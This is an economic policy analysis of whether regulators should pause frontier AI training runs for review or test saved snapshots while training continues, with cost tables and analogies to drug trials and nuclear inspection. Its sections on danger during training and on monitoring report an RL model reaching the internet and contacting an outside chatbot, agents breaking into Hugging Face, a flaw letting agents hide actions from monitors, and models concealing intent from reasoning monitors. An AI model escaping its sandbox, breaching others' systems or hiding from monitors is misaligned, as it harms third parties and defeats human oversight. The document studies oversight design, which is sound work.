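The chance of failure is the least certain input, because there is no record of such reviews to estimate it from. Even a short record would leave a wide range. If the true failure rate were 26%, a regulator would still see ten passes in a row about one time in 20, and the expected cost would be $13.1 million. The rate also depends on how strict the tests are and how often they fail a safe model.

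*T*, by contrast, can be too high. The examiners may find a serious fault on day 3, and the rules should require them to report it then. If failing verdicts come halfway through the review on average, the expected cost falls to about $1.3 million.

Testing the snapshot also takes accelerators. During a full hold, the examiners can use the idle ones, but when training continues, the run is using them all. If the tests need 1,000 extra accelerators for 14 days, the testing costs $1 million at the example price, and the developer or the regulator pays that whether or not the model passes.

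The formula assumes that at least *T* days of training remain. In the example run, a 90-day review that starts on day 50 lasts until day 140, but training ends on day 100. If the snapshot fails, 50 days of accelerator time are lost, not 90, although the model can still be 90 days late. The rules also have to bar the developer from releasing the finished model before the verdict.

### A verdict on an older model

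On day 64, the examiners give their verdict on the model as it was on day 50. By then the run has continued for 14 more days and used 28% more computing than went into the snapshot. Even if the examiners approve the snapshot, the developer continues with a model that no outsider has tested.

The gap is larger early in the run. Training during a 14-day review adds 70% to the compute already used if the review starts on day 20, but 17.5% if it starts on day 80. If the review starts on day 50, training adds 28% over 14 days or 60% over 30 days.

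On average, 28% more compute changes a model only slightly. In a scaling law OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a language model's error falls roughly as the 0.05 power of compute, so the extra training lowers it by a little over 1%. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, called for tests at least once per doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). Without better methods, the example run would take until day 100 to double its day-50 compute.

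However, an average can hide a sudden change in one ability. *Certified Safe* warns of "emergent" capabilities, which appear abruptly and are hard to predict. Compute is also a poor guide if the run moves from pretraining to RL during the review. Two weeks of RL might teach the model to carry out a long task with tools, in which case approval of the snapshot would be weak evidence that the newer model is safe.

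The examiners can allow for some of this by leaving a margin. *Certified Safe* calls for a "safety buffer", meaning that safeguards must handle capabilities somewhat beyond the forecast. In a snapshot review, the examiners would judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a model with 28% more training, and would fail a snapshot just short of a dangerous ability. More models would then fail, and if the chance of failure rises from 5% to 10%, the expected cost rises to $5 million with D at zero.

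### Danger during training

A model can also do harm while the examiners are still testing the snapshot. On 20 September 2026, a model in an RL run at OpenAI was working on a search task in an environment that should have had no live internet access. It gained limited access and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic stop didn't work, and staff were unsure whether the run was supposed to end. OpenAI stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard. The company's safety case (its written argument that the run was safe) had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The monitoring worked, but the internet restrictions failed. OpenAI said the run's scoring already penalized such behaviour correctly.

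A full hold would have prevented this incident only if the run had been on hold that day, or if the examiners had found the weakness beforehand. A model that passes a full hold goes on to the same training two weeks later, with the same risks. The extra danger in a snapshot review therefore comes mainly from models that will fail, because they get up to 14 more days of training before the review ends. At a 5% chance of failure, this adds an average of at most 0.7 days per review (0.05 × 14).

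The halt-on-failure rule depends on a stop that works, so the September failure matters here too. By November, OpenAI had a central system that halts a model within 35 seconds of the decision, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. A regulator could ask for a practice stop before the hold point. At 16 minutes per restart, a practice stop costs the example run about $40,000.

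### Whether the developer will stop

By day 64 the developer has spent $230 million on accelerator time for the run, up from $180 million at the snapshot. It can't get that money back whatever it decides. People often let such spending influence their decisions, though a purely rational company would ignore it, and a team that has watched its model improve for another two weeks may find reasons to doubt the examiners.

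The developer also has a more rational reason to dispute borderline results or ask for more tests. In a full hold, the idle time costs the same whether the model passes or fails, but in a snapshot review, the developer loses $50.4 million and two weeks only if the model fails. A cautious regulator may be reluctant to impose such a loss on thin evidence.

Some evidence suggests that schedules can override warnings. Two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to messages described in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. This was pressure to meet a release date rather than reluctance to abandon money already spent. OpenAI has also given up expensive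 work since then, as it never resumed the September run and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's September guidelines are meant to make stopping easier. Before an RL run starts or continues, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a "dissent report" looking for flaws in it. Several senior managers then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that if a new problem undermines the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately. But all of these people work for the company that would bear the loss. A regulator could avoid depending on them by having the run stop automatically at the deadline unless the examiners have approved it.

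### Limits on the continued run

The regulator can reduce both the outdated verdict and the danger by restricting what happens during the review. One option is a cap on added computing. If the cap lets the run continue for *k* days and the accelerators then stand idle until the verdict, the expected cost becomes:

*expected cost = (C + D) × [(T − k) + p × k]*

The developer always loses the idle days, and with probability *p* it also loses the *k* days of training. This table assumes a 5% chance of failure, no delay cost and no other work for the idle accelerators:

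| Cap on added compute | Days of training allowed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | $41.9 million |
| 10% | 5 | $33.3 million |
| 20% | 10 | $16.2 million |
| 28% | 14 | $2.5 million |

Each day of training that the cap allows saves $3.4 million, so a low cap gives up most of the benefit of a snapshot review. The regulator should therefore base the cap on how far ahead the examiners trust the forecasts, rather than set it low just to be safe. Moving the idle accelerators to other work would reduce the cost of a low cap.

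Another option is to continue pretraining but delay RL until the review ends. This removes most of the danger during the review, because the model takes no actions while pretraining on fixed text. The delay costs nothing if the review ends before RL is due to start. If RL is due to start on day 60, pretraining continues for 10 days and the cluster then sits idle for four, which costs $16.2 million, the same as a 20% cap. The verdict would still be out of date, because the added pretraining can give the model abilities that only show up after RL.

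A regulator could also let RL continue without tools or network access. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, before it had finished assessing Astra's hacking abilities. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools so that, it said, "further development of this model happens safely and securely". This is probably the closest precedent for reviewing a snapshot while training continues under limits, although OpenAI was assessing its own model and also paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules.

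Since October, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without internet access. It cites the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A network ban is less disruptive than a ban on tools, because a model can still run code in a sandbox or search a stored copy of the web. If most of an RL run's tasks need tools, banning those as well would leave few tasks to train on. OpenAI hasn't published how much either restriction slows learning. If a restriction made the 14 days of training 20% less useful, it would cost the example run about $10 million.

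A ban is also hard to enforce. The September run should have had no internet access. After the July incident, OpenAI kept some connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and its own testing agents found that almost all of them had weaknesses that gave limited internet access. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened the network restrictions. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported in October.

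With a short screening hold, training stops for a day or two while the examiners run their quickest tests. It then continues during the rest of the review. Suppose the screening takes two of the 14 days and catches half of the models that would fail. With D at zero, the expected cost is:

*$3.6 million × (2 + 0.025 × 12) = $8.3 million*

The extra restart adds about $40,000 if it works the first time, or $0.6 million with the four-hour allowance for a planned stop. Even without the restart, screening costs more than three times as much as a plain snapshot review, so the training time it saves doesn't cover its cost. Its benefit is safety, because it cuts the average time spent training a model that will fail from 0.7 days to 0.3. The examiners could also do the same quick tests first without stopping training, which would save the $7.2 million of idle time but leave the model training for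 those two days.

The cheapest remedy for an outdated verdict is a second check, run on the newest checkpoint. It could use the cheap tests that *Certified Safe* would have developers run most often. If the check starts on day 64 and takes two days, the approved model will be only about 3% behind the current one in training compute, instead of 28%. If the model fails, the developer has to go back 16 days to the snapshot that passed the full review, which costs $57.6 million. If 1% of models fail the second check, the expected cost is about $0.6 million. Quick tests can miss a danger that takes two weeks to find, so the second check mainly protects against large, obvious changes.

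### The price of constant monitoring

A test of a saved copy can't detect what the current model is doing, so a snapshot review of an RL run needs live monitoring as well. In OpenAI's system, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

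The whole process can take about an hour, and a model that has already reached an outside system can do damage in less time than that. OpenAI's September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

At OpenAI's estimate of about 20% of the monitored inference compute, the cost over a 14-day review depends on how much of the example cluster generates output:

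| Share of the cluster doing inference | Monitoring cost per day | Over a 14-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretraining) | none | none |
| 20% | $144,000 | $2.0 million |
| 50% | $360,000 | $5.0 million |
| 80% | $576,000 | $8.1 million |

In an RL run that uses half its accelerators for inference, monitoring costs twice as much as the expected loss from a failed review, and together they come to about $7.6 million. If the developer already monitors all its RL training, as OpenAI now does for its most capable models, the review adds no monitoring cost.

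A reviewer can't use OpenAI's 20% compute cost figure to check a company's total monitoring cost because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

False alarms add less to the cost. Training continues while staff look into an alert, so a false alarm they clear within 30 minutes uses no cluster time. If they then need to pause the run for an hour, and the restart takes 16 minutes, the false alarm costs about $190,000. Ten of these during a review would cost $1.9 million.

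Monitoring can miss problems too. OpenAI's earlier research found that monitoring a model's written reasoning doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent. The monitors did detect the September incident, so they are a useful addition to a snapshot review of RL. But they are a poor substitute for one, because a model may have a dangerous ability that it never uses during training.

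### Interim results in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long examined results while a study continues. In many large drug trials, an independent committee looks at the data collected so far at planned times, often while doctors are still recruiting patients. It can see which treatment each group received, while the company running the trial usually can't. If the drug is clearly harmful, or clearly better than the alternative, the committee can recommend stopping the trial early.

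The researchers set the rules for stopping before the trial begins, partly because repeated checks increase the chance of a false positive. Testing the data five times at the usual 5% level raises that chance to about 14%. To compensate, they require stronger evidence at each check, especially the early ones. Repeated snapshot reviews have a similar problem. If each of five independent reviews wrongly fails 5% of safe models, about 23% of safe runs will fail at least once, and each wrongful failure costs the example run $50.4 million.

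The interim review of a clinical trial can also be out of date by the time it is finished, because patients continue to join after the cut-off date for the data. If the drug is harmful, some of them receive it before the committee reports. Researchers follow these patients and add their results to the analysis. Similarly, examiners can test the later checkpoints before the developer deletes them.

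Unlike a drug under review, an AI model that is still training keeps changing. A closer comparison is an early drug trial in which researchers give one dose to a small group and check the results before giving a higher dose to the next group. They pause at each step because the next dose may be more dangerous than any tested so far.

A 2006 drug trial in London showed the danger of going ahead too quickly. Six healthy volunteers received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms appeared only after the last volunteer had received the drug, and all six became critically ill. An expert group set up by the British government then recommended waiting long enough between the first volunteers to observe any reaction. By analogy, continuing a run during the review is easier to defend when the added training is the same kind as before. The case for stopping is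 stronger before a large increase in computing, or before a model uses tools for the first time.

### Hold points and witness points in nuclear construction

Nuclear construction uses both kinds of review on the same project. At a hold point, work may not continue until the inspector agrees. US quality rules for nuclear plants require the builder to mark mandatory hold points in its documents. At a witness point, the builder tells the inspector when the work will take place so the inspector can watch, but the work goes ahead even if the inspector doesn't come.

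Builders often put hold points before steps that are hard to undo or that hide earlier work. Steel reinforcement, for example, is hard to inspect once it is covered in concrete. A witness point makes more sense when the inspector can still check the result later and the builder can still repair it.

A snapshot review is stricter than a witness point, because it always includes an examination and a failure undoes the work. Still, the same question of what can be undone helps decide where a training run has to stop. The developer can reverse 14 days of pretraining by reloading a file, as long as nobody has stolen or used the later checkpoints, but it can't reverse a break-in at another company or a release that has put the weights on other people's computers. This suggests using snapshot reviews during pretraining and full holds before RL with tools, before any access to live networks, and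 before release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release. A regulator that set its hold points at the same transitions could examine the model while the company completed its own review. The run would then be idle for the longer of the two reviews, instead of for both in turn.

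## Comparing the arrangements on one training run

A regulator could handle the example run's 14-day review in four ways: a full hold with idle accelerators, a full hold in which other work recovers 70% of the accelerators' value (r = 0.7), a snapshot review that the model has a 5% chance of failing (p = 0.05), or a screening hold with three days of quick tests and 11 of continued training. The table compares their costs, assuming the cluster is worth $3.6 million a day (C).

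| Arrangement | Calculation with D at zero | Cost with D at zero | Cost with D at $4.1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hold, idle accelerators | 14 × $3.6 million | $50.4 million | $107.8 million |
| Full hold, r = 0.7 | 14 × 0.3 × $3.6 million | $15.1 million | $72.5 million |
| Snapshot review, p = 5% | 0.05 × 14 × $3.6 million | $2.5 million | $5.4 million |
| Three-day screening hold, then 11 days of training | 3 × $3.6 million + 0.05 × 11 × $3.6 million | $12.8 million | $27.3 million |

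The last column adds the cost of finishing late when the model's earning period has a fixed end date. A full hold makes the model 14 days late however the accelerators are used, which adds 14 × $4.1 million, or $57.4 million, to both versions. A snapshot review adds 5% of that, or $2.9 million. The screening hold always delays the model by three days and has a 5% chance of delaying it by another 11. The average delay is 3.55 days, which adds $14.6 million.

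These totals leave out restart costs, which wouldn't change the ranking at the $600,000 allowance for a planned stop. The snapshot review's total also leaves out $1 million for test accelerators and, for an RL run that uses half its cluster for inference, about $5 million for monitoring. Including both brings it to about $8.6 million, still the lowest of the four.

An r of 0.7 is fairly optimistic. To reach 0.7, a developer that refills 85% of the hours needs work worth 82% as much as the paused training. Redeployment saves $35.3 million in either column, but the saving is 70% of the bill when D is zero and only a third when D is $4.1 million.

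The screening hold and the redeployed full hold cost about the same when D is zero, but the full hold costs over two and a half times as much when D is high. The table assumes the accelerators sit idle during the three-day screening hold. If filling the cluster takes a day and clearing it takes half a day, substitute work that gives an r of 0.7 over 14 days would give 0.39 over three. Running that work would cut the cost of the screening hold to about $8.5 million when D is zero.

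### When a full hold costs less

Over a review of T days, a full hold costs T × [(1 − r) × C + D], and a snapshot review costs T × p × (C + D). T cancels, so the full hold is cheaper when:

*(1 − r) × C + D < p × (C + D)*

If D is zero, C also cancels and the condition becomes r > 1 − p. At a 5% chance of failure, r has to exceed 0.95. It can't get that high in a 14-day hold if the developer loses a day and a half filling and clearing the cluster, because other work, even if equally valuable, would then fill only 89% of the hold. With those losses, the hold would have to last more than 30 days.

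When a late finish costs money, redeployment alone may not be enough. This table gives the chance of failure above which a full hold becomes the cheaper choice:

| Recovery share (r) | D is zero | D is $0.41 million a day | D is $4.1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 37% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 10% | 53% |

In the bottom row, the developer recovers the full value of its accelerators and still loses money because the model is late. With D at $4.1 million, a full hold is cheaper only if more than half of all models fail, and a developer that expected that failure rate would probably test the model further before submitting it. For most plausible inputs, then, a full hold can be justified only on safety grounds.

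### What the extra safety has to be worth

With redeployment, the full hold costs $12.6 million more than the snapshot review if D is zero, and $67.1 million more if D is $4.1 million a day. That is worth paying if it is less than the expected harm the hold prevents. The required reduction in the probability of harm is:

*reduction needed = extra cost ÷ value of the harm*

The hold has to cut the probability of a harm valued at $10 billion by about 0.13 percentage points (one in 800) when D is zero, and by 0.67 points (one in 150) with the higher D.

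| Value of the harm | Reduction needed, D is zero | Reduction needed, D is $4.1 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.3 percentage points | 6.7 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| $100 billion | 0.013 | 0.067 |
| $1 trillion | 0.0013 | 0.0067 |

The hold mainly prevents harm from the 5% of models that fail. To get the 0.13-point reduction at which the hold pays for itself, one failing model in 40 would have to cause a $10 billion harm during the extra 14 days of training that a snapshot review allows. With the higher D, it would have to be about one in seven.

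One in 40 looks far too high for pretraining, because the main danger there is theft of the later checkpoints. That figure is more believable for RL with tools, especially if the examiners are checking whether the model can break into other systems.

The hold also can't reduce the probability of harm by more than 5 percentage points, which is the reduction if every failing model would otherwise cause the harm. At that limit, the harm would have to cost at least $252 million to justify the hold when D is zero, or $1.3 billion with the higher D.

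In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported that experts estimated the computing OpenAI used to investigate probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes Hugging Face's own losses and the delay to OpenAI's research, but an incident on that scale wouldn't justify stopping every run for two weeks. Full holds would make sense only as a way to prevent much worse incidents.

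A screening hold gives some of the same protection. If the three days of quick tests catch half of the failing models, the average time they spend training falls from 0.7 days per review to 0.28. Each day avoided costs about $22 million with D at zero and $47 million with the higher D, compared with $18 million and $96 million for the redeployed full hold. Screening is therefore much better value when delay is expensive, if the quick tests work. If they catch nothing, each day avoided costs $68 million even with D at zero.

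### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and shows how much more a redeployed full hold costs than a snapshot review. The starting values are one 14-day review, an r of 0.7 and a p of 5%.

| Input | Range | Extra cost, D is zero | Extra cost, D is $4.1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the review | 7 to 30 days | $6.3 million to $27.0 million | $33.6 million to $143.9 million |
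| Number of 14-day reviews | 1 to 4 | $12.6 million to $50.4 million | $67.1 million to $268.5 million |
| Recovery share (r) | 0.9 to 0.3 | $2.5 million to $32.8 million | $57.1 million to $87.3 million |
| Chance of failure (p) | 20% to 1% | $5.0 million to $14.6 million | $51.0 million to $71.4 million |

The number of reviews has the largest effect on the bill, but the regulator sets it, so it needs little estimating. Among the uncertain inputs, D matters most, and raising it from zero to $4.1 million adds $54.5 million. For a model that adds $10 billion of revenue a year, with a D of $13.7 million, the extra cost reaches $195 million. The recovery share has a large effect only when D is low.

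A longer review raises the extra cost of a hold, but it also gives a failing model more time to do harm if training continues. If the danger is about the same each day, these two effects cancel, and a 30-day hold is as worthwhile as a 7-day one. The number of reviews also doesn't affect whether holding is worthwhile if each review carries the same risk.

The chance of failure has a modest effect on cost but a very large one on the decision. When more models fail, the hold costs less relative to a snapshot review and also protects against more dangerous models. This table shows how likely a failing model would have to be to cause a $10 billion harm during the 14 days:

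| Chance of failure (p) | D is zero | D is $4.1 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.6% | 71% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Raising p from 1% to 20% lowers the requirement by a factor of 58 when D is zero. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers it by a factor of 13. A regulator with limited time should therefore focus on estimating p for the particular run. The best evidence available is probably the developer's own test results from just before the hold point. A full hold is much easier to defend if those results are close to the failing line than if they are far below it.

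### Objections to the calculation

Disasters are too rare for anyone to measure the probability of harm, p, well enough to check it against these thresholds. Suppose 100 failing models each trained for another 14 days without a disaster. The true rate could still be 3%, which is above the 2.5% that justifies the hold. If 5% of models fail, finding 100 failing models would take about 2,000 reviews.

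Some legal scholars conclude that regulators should act without such a calculation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international duty to regulate AI. For dangers to which nobody can assign a probability, it cites Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which a bad enough worst case justifies intervention even without conclusive evidence. It also quotes the European Commission's position that the proportionality of precautionary rules "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis".

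The principle supports acting on the danger, but it is less useful for choosing between a full hold and a snapshot review, since both are interventions. The break-even figure helps with that choice because a regulator can use it without knowing the probability. The regulator only has to judge whether one failing model in 40 is plausibly too high or too low, and it can defend that judgement in public.

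The worst harms also have no agreed price. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models economic growth under the threat of extinction and calculates what a planner acting for everyone would pay to avoid it. Under a moderate assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the planner would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Under stronger assumptions, the planner would either give up almost all consumption or prefer not to build the technology.

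With prices like that, nearly every hold passes the calculation. At $1 trillion, the required reduction is about one in 79,000, and nobody could tell whether a particular hold achieves it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) avoids setting a price by reporting risk and cost separately. In its scenario, one policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The reader has to decide whether that is a good trade. A regulator could likewise publish the extra cost of $12.6 million to $67.1 million beside a description of the harm it fears.

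A third difficulty is that the developer pays for the hold, while most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer comparing only its own costs would nearly always choose the snapshot review. Competition widens the gap, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows with a scenario of three competing developers. The paper measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, the developers would accept another month of delay if it lowered cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A developer competing on its own would require a reduction of 8.3 points, 33 times as much.

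Of that 8.3-point difference, 7.5 points come from the chance of winning the market, 0.5 from the danger to rivals that each developer ignores, and 0.25 from the ordinary cost of waiting for money. These figures are illustrative because they depend on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and an assumed speed of racing. The model also counts only the developers' own losses from a catastrophe, and including everyone else's would make the private calculation look even worse.

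Under the same model, D appears to overstate what a delay costs society. A month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by about 1.08. If a 14-day hold delays one of three equal developers, its chance of winning the market falls from 33.3% to 32.6%. If winning is worth $10 billion, the delay costs the developer about $76 million in expected value, or $5.5 million a day, close to the higher D. But its rivals together gain the same amount, so a regulator concerned with the whole economy shouldn't count that transfer as a loss.

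The social cost of a late finish should include the loss to customers, who wait longer for a better model, but D leaves this out. The social cost could therefore be above or below D, and a regulator should treat the column with D at $4.1 million as the developer's estimate of its own loss.

### What economic models of pacing add

Several economists published models in 2026 of when AI developers should slow down, but none of the models includes the cost of an idle cluster. For example, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that development has no direct cost, so a firm that pauses loses only profit. The models also deal with months or years of slower progress, while a checkpoint review takes weeks. They can't replace the four-way comparison, but some of their reasoning applies to it.

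Having a model and training it further are separate dangers, and in Gan's work on risk ceilings, a pause removes only the second. If nobody learns anything during the pause, it just adds time at the current level of danger, unless growing compute lets the developer move faster afterwards. With growing compute, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learned nothing, because the developer would pass through the later, more dangerous stages more quickly. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the probability.

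The compute effect hardly matters over 14 days on a fixed cluster, but the point about learning does. A full hold and a snapshot review use the same tests on the same model, so the examiners learn just as much either way. A developer or regulator therefore shouldn't list "time to understand the model" as a benefit of the hold. The hold instead adds 14 days in which the model doesn't become more capable.

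Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, come closest to addressing the choice between the arrangements. In their model, people learn about a technology both by waiting and by expanding its use. Expansion teaches them faster, but they can't undo it if the technology turns out to be dangerous. The best protection against the worst case is a limit on how far the technology may expand in each period, which changes as evidence arrives. It is also the only such policy that a regulator never has a reason to abandon later.

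That is closer to a snapshot review with a cap on added compute than to a full hold. The argument for caution is weaker here because their technology can't be reversed, while a developer can reload the snapshot. The argument regains its force when RL with tools could cause lasting harm. Their proof concerns guarantees and includes no dollar costs, so it can't determine the size of the cap.

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two competing firms would slow down without a regulator. In their model, danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. The firms race when the danger is low, but hold back when it is high because a disaster would end both firms' profits. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.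 Publishing which developers had reached a hold point would reduce that secrecy, and a regulator could do this under either a full hold or a snapshot review.

Repeated holds might let a foreign rival that faces no such rules catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a follower six months behind the leading country. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Both estimates depend on an assumed scenario, but they give a sense of scale.

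A single 14-day hold is about 4% of a 12-month lead, or 10% of a 4.4-month lead. Four holds in each of two consecutive runs would total 112 days, close to 4.4 months. The lead should shrink by less than that, because a hold stops one model while the country's other AI research continues. Even so, a regulator planning many full holds should estimate their combined effect on the lead, which the sum of the separate bills would not include.

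## Whether pause costs favour the largest developers

Two developers that stop identical clusters for 14 days each lose $50.4 million of accelerator time. This absolute cost grows with cluster size. The burden is the cost relative to the developer's means of absorbing it, which are its cash and the other work it can run on the idle accelerators. The largest developers tend to have the highest absolute costs and the lowest burdens, so each side of the argument can cite one of these measures.

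### One hold, three developers

Suppose three developers each stop the example run for 14 days. The first has 200,000 accelerators, so the run uses a quarter of them. The second has about 83,000, and the run uses 60%. The third is a start-up that rents a single cluster of 50,000 accelerators and has $600 million in cash when the hold begins.

The share of paused hours that a developer can refill depends on how much other work it already runs:

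*h = g × (1 − f) ÷ f, up to a maximum of 1*

Here *f* is the share of the fleet that the paused run occupies, and *g* is the fraction by which the other work can grow at short notice. The table assumes that *g* is 25%, somewhat more than the 17.2% OpenAI managed in a week, and that the extra work is worth 60% as much as the paused training. The cash figures for the first two developers are also assumptions.

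| | Run uses a quarter of the fleet | Run uses 60% of the fleet | Start-up with one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators on other work | 150,000 | 33,000 | none |
| Paused hours refilled (h) | 75% | 17% | 0% |
| Recovery share (r) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cost of the hold | $27.7 million | $45.4 million | $50.4 million |
| Cash | $20 billion | $5 billion | $600 million |
| Cost as a share of cash | 0.14% | 0.9% | 8.4% |

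The start-up's cost is less than twice the first developer's, but its burden is about 60 times as heavy. Most of this gap comes from the difference in the two companies' cash. Even if neither could redeploy anything, the start-up's burden would still be 33 times as heavy.

Setting r to zero is a harsh assumption for the start-up, which may have an older model to serve or experiments to run. If it filled 30% of the idle hours with work worth 60% as much as the paused training, its cost would fall to $41.3 million, or 6.9% of its cash.

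At $3.6 million a day, a start-up with $600 million could pay for 167 days of the cluster, before salaries. The rest of the run needs 50 days, so the start-up would finish with about $370 million after a 14-day hold, or $96 million after a 90-day hold. A start-up that reached the hold point with less than $230 million couldn't finish the run after a 14-day hold.

The end of the lease may be a bigger problem. If the start-up rented the cluster for exactly 100 days, it needs another 14 to finish the run. At a short-notice price of $6 per chip-hour, those days would cost $100.8 million, or 16.8% of its cash. If the supplier has already promised the machines to another customer, the start-up can't continue training without finding another cluster. A developer with a large fleet can finish the run on other accelerators.

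For the richest developers, $50.4 million is a small sum. Reuters (2026) relayed a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about $123 million a day, so the hold costs as much as OpenAI burns in about ten hours. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because cash burn measures how fast a company is losing money, not how much it has left. The burn figure also already includes much of what OpenAI pays for its accelerators.

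Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The hold would cost 0.04% of that. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks that held more cash at the end of June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than it holds, but it can clearly pay for a two-week stop. It has already delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Yet on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does, which suggests that it worries more about competitors than about the cost of a pause.

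A developer's position can change within a year. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on computing and infrastructure between April and June 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same months of 2026, according to the accounts cited by Gan. The example run's $360 million of accelerator time equals 26% of the 2025 amount and 6% of the 2026 amount. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs rose 2.4-fold a year up to 2023. If the example run's cost had grown at that rate, its share would still have fallen from 26% to 16%.

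### Other advantages of size

A large developer can usually borrow at a lower rate, but interest is a small part of its advantage. Borrowing $50.4 million for a year costs $4.5 million at 9% and $10.1 million at 20%, a difference of about 1% of the start-up's cash. The start-up may find no lender, because its main asset is a model that might fail the review. It therefore has to raise enough money before the run starts to cover the longest plausible hold, rather than the average one.

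Large customers also have more influence over their contracts. Anthropic pays the cloud company Nscale only as Nscale delivers capacity and Anthropic accepts it, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic can also end $34.9 billion of a $41.3 billion agreement with Lambda, another cloud company, if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time. But these terms protect Anthropic when its suppliers fail. Even the largest customers may not be protected against a regulator's hold, though they are better placed to ask for that protection than a company renting one cluster for 100 days.

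Developers that own a cloud business have a further advantage because they can sell the idle hours to existing customers. If one sold 80% of the paused hours at $2.50 per chip-hour, r would be 0.67 and the hold would cost it $16.8 million. A renter would first need permission to sublet, and at the earlier r of 0.30 the hold would cost it $35.3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are renters, so this advantage goes mainly to companies such as Google.

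Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes. During a hold, a cloud supplier with a take-or-pay contract would still be paid by its paused competitor, and it might also set the price of any extra weeks the competitor needs. A regulator should at least know who supplies the cluster before stopping a run.

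Large developers have staff who handle regulation full-time, and many have worked with government testers on earlier models. They may also help write the rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this criticism of the voluntary commitment that leading AI companies agreed with the White House in September 2026. Smaller developers had no say in it, although courts may come to judge them by it. The commitment calls for internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee, whether a company has 300 employees or 5,000.

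### Firm size and regulation in other industries

The broadest evidence on compliance costs covers the whole American economy. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) combines data on the occupations at individual workplaces with descriptions of the work each occupation involves. It estimates that firms spend an average of 1.34% of their wage bill on complying with rules. A later version (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) gives a range of 1.34% to 3.33% for 2002 to 2014.

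In the published article, Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of wages spent on compliance peaks in firms with around 500 employees, where it is 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. The share is therefore about 25% higher in the largest firms than in the smallest. A well-funded AI challenger with several hundred employees would be near the peak.

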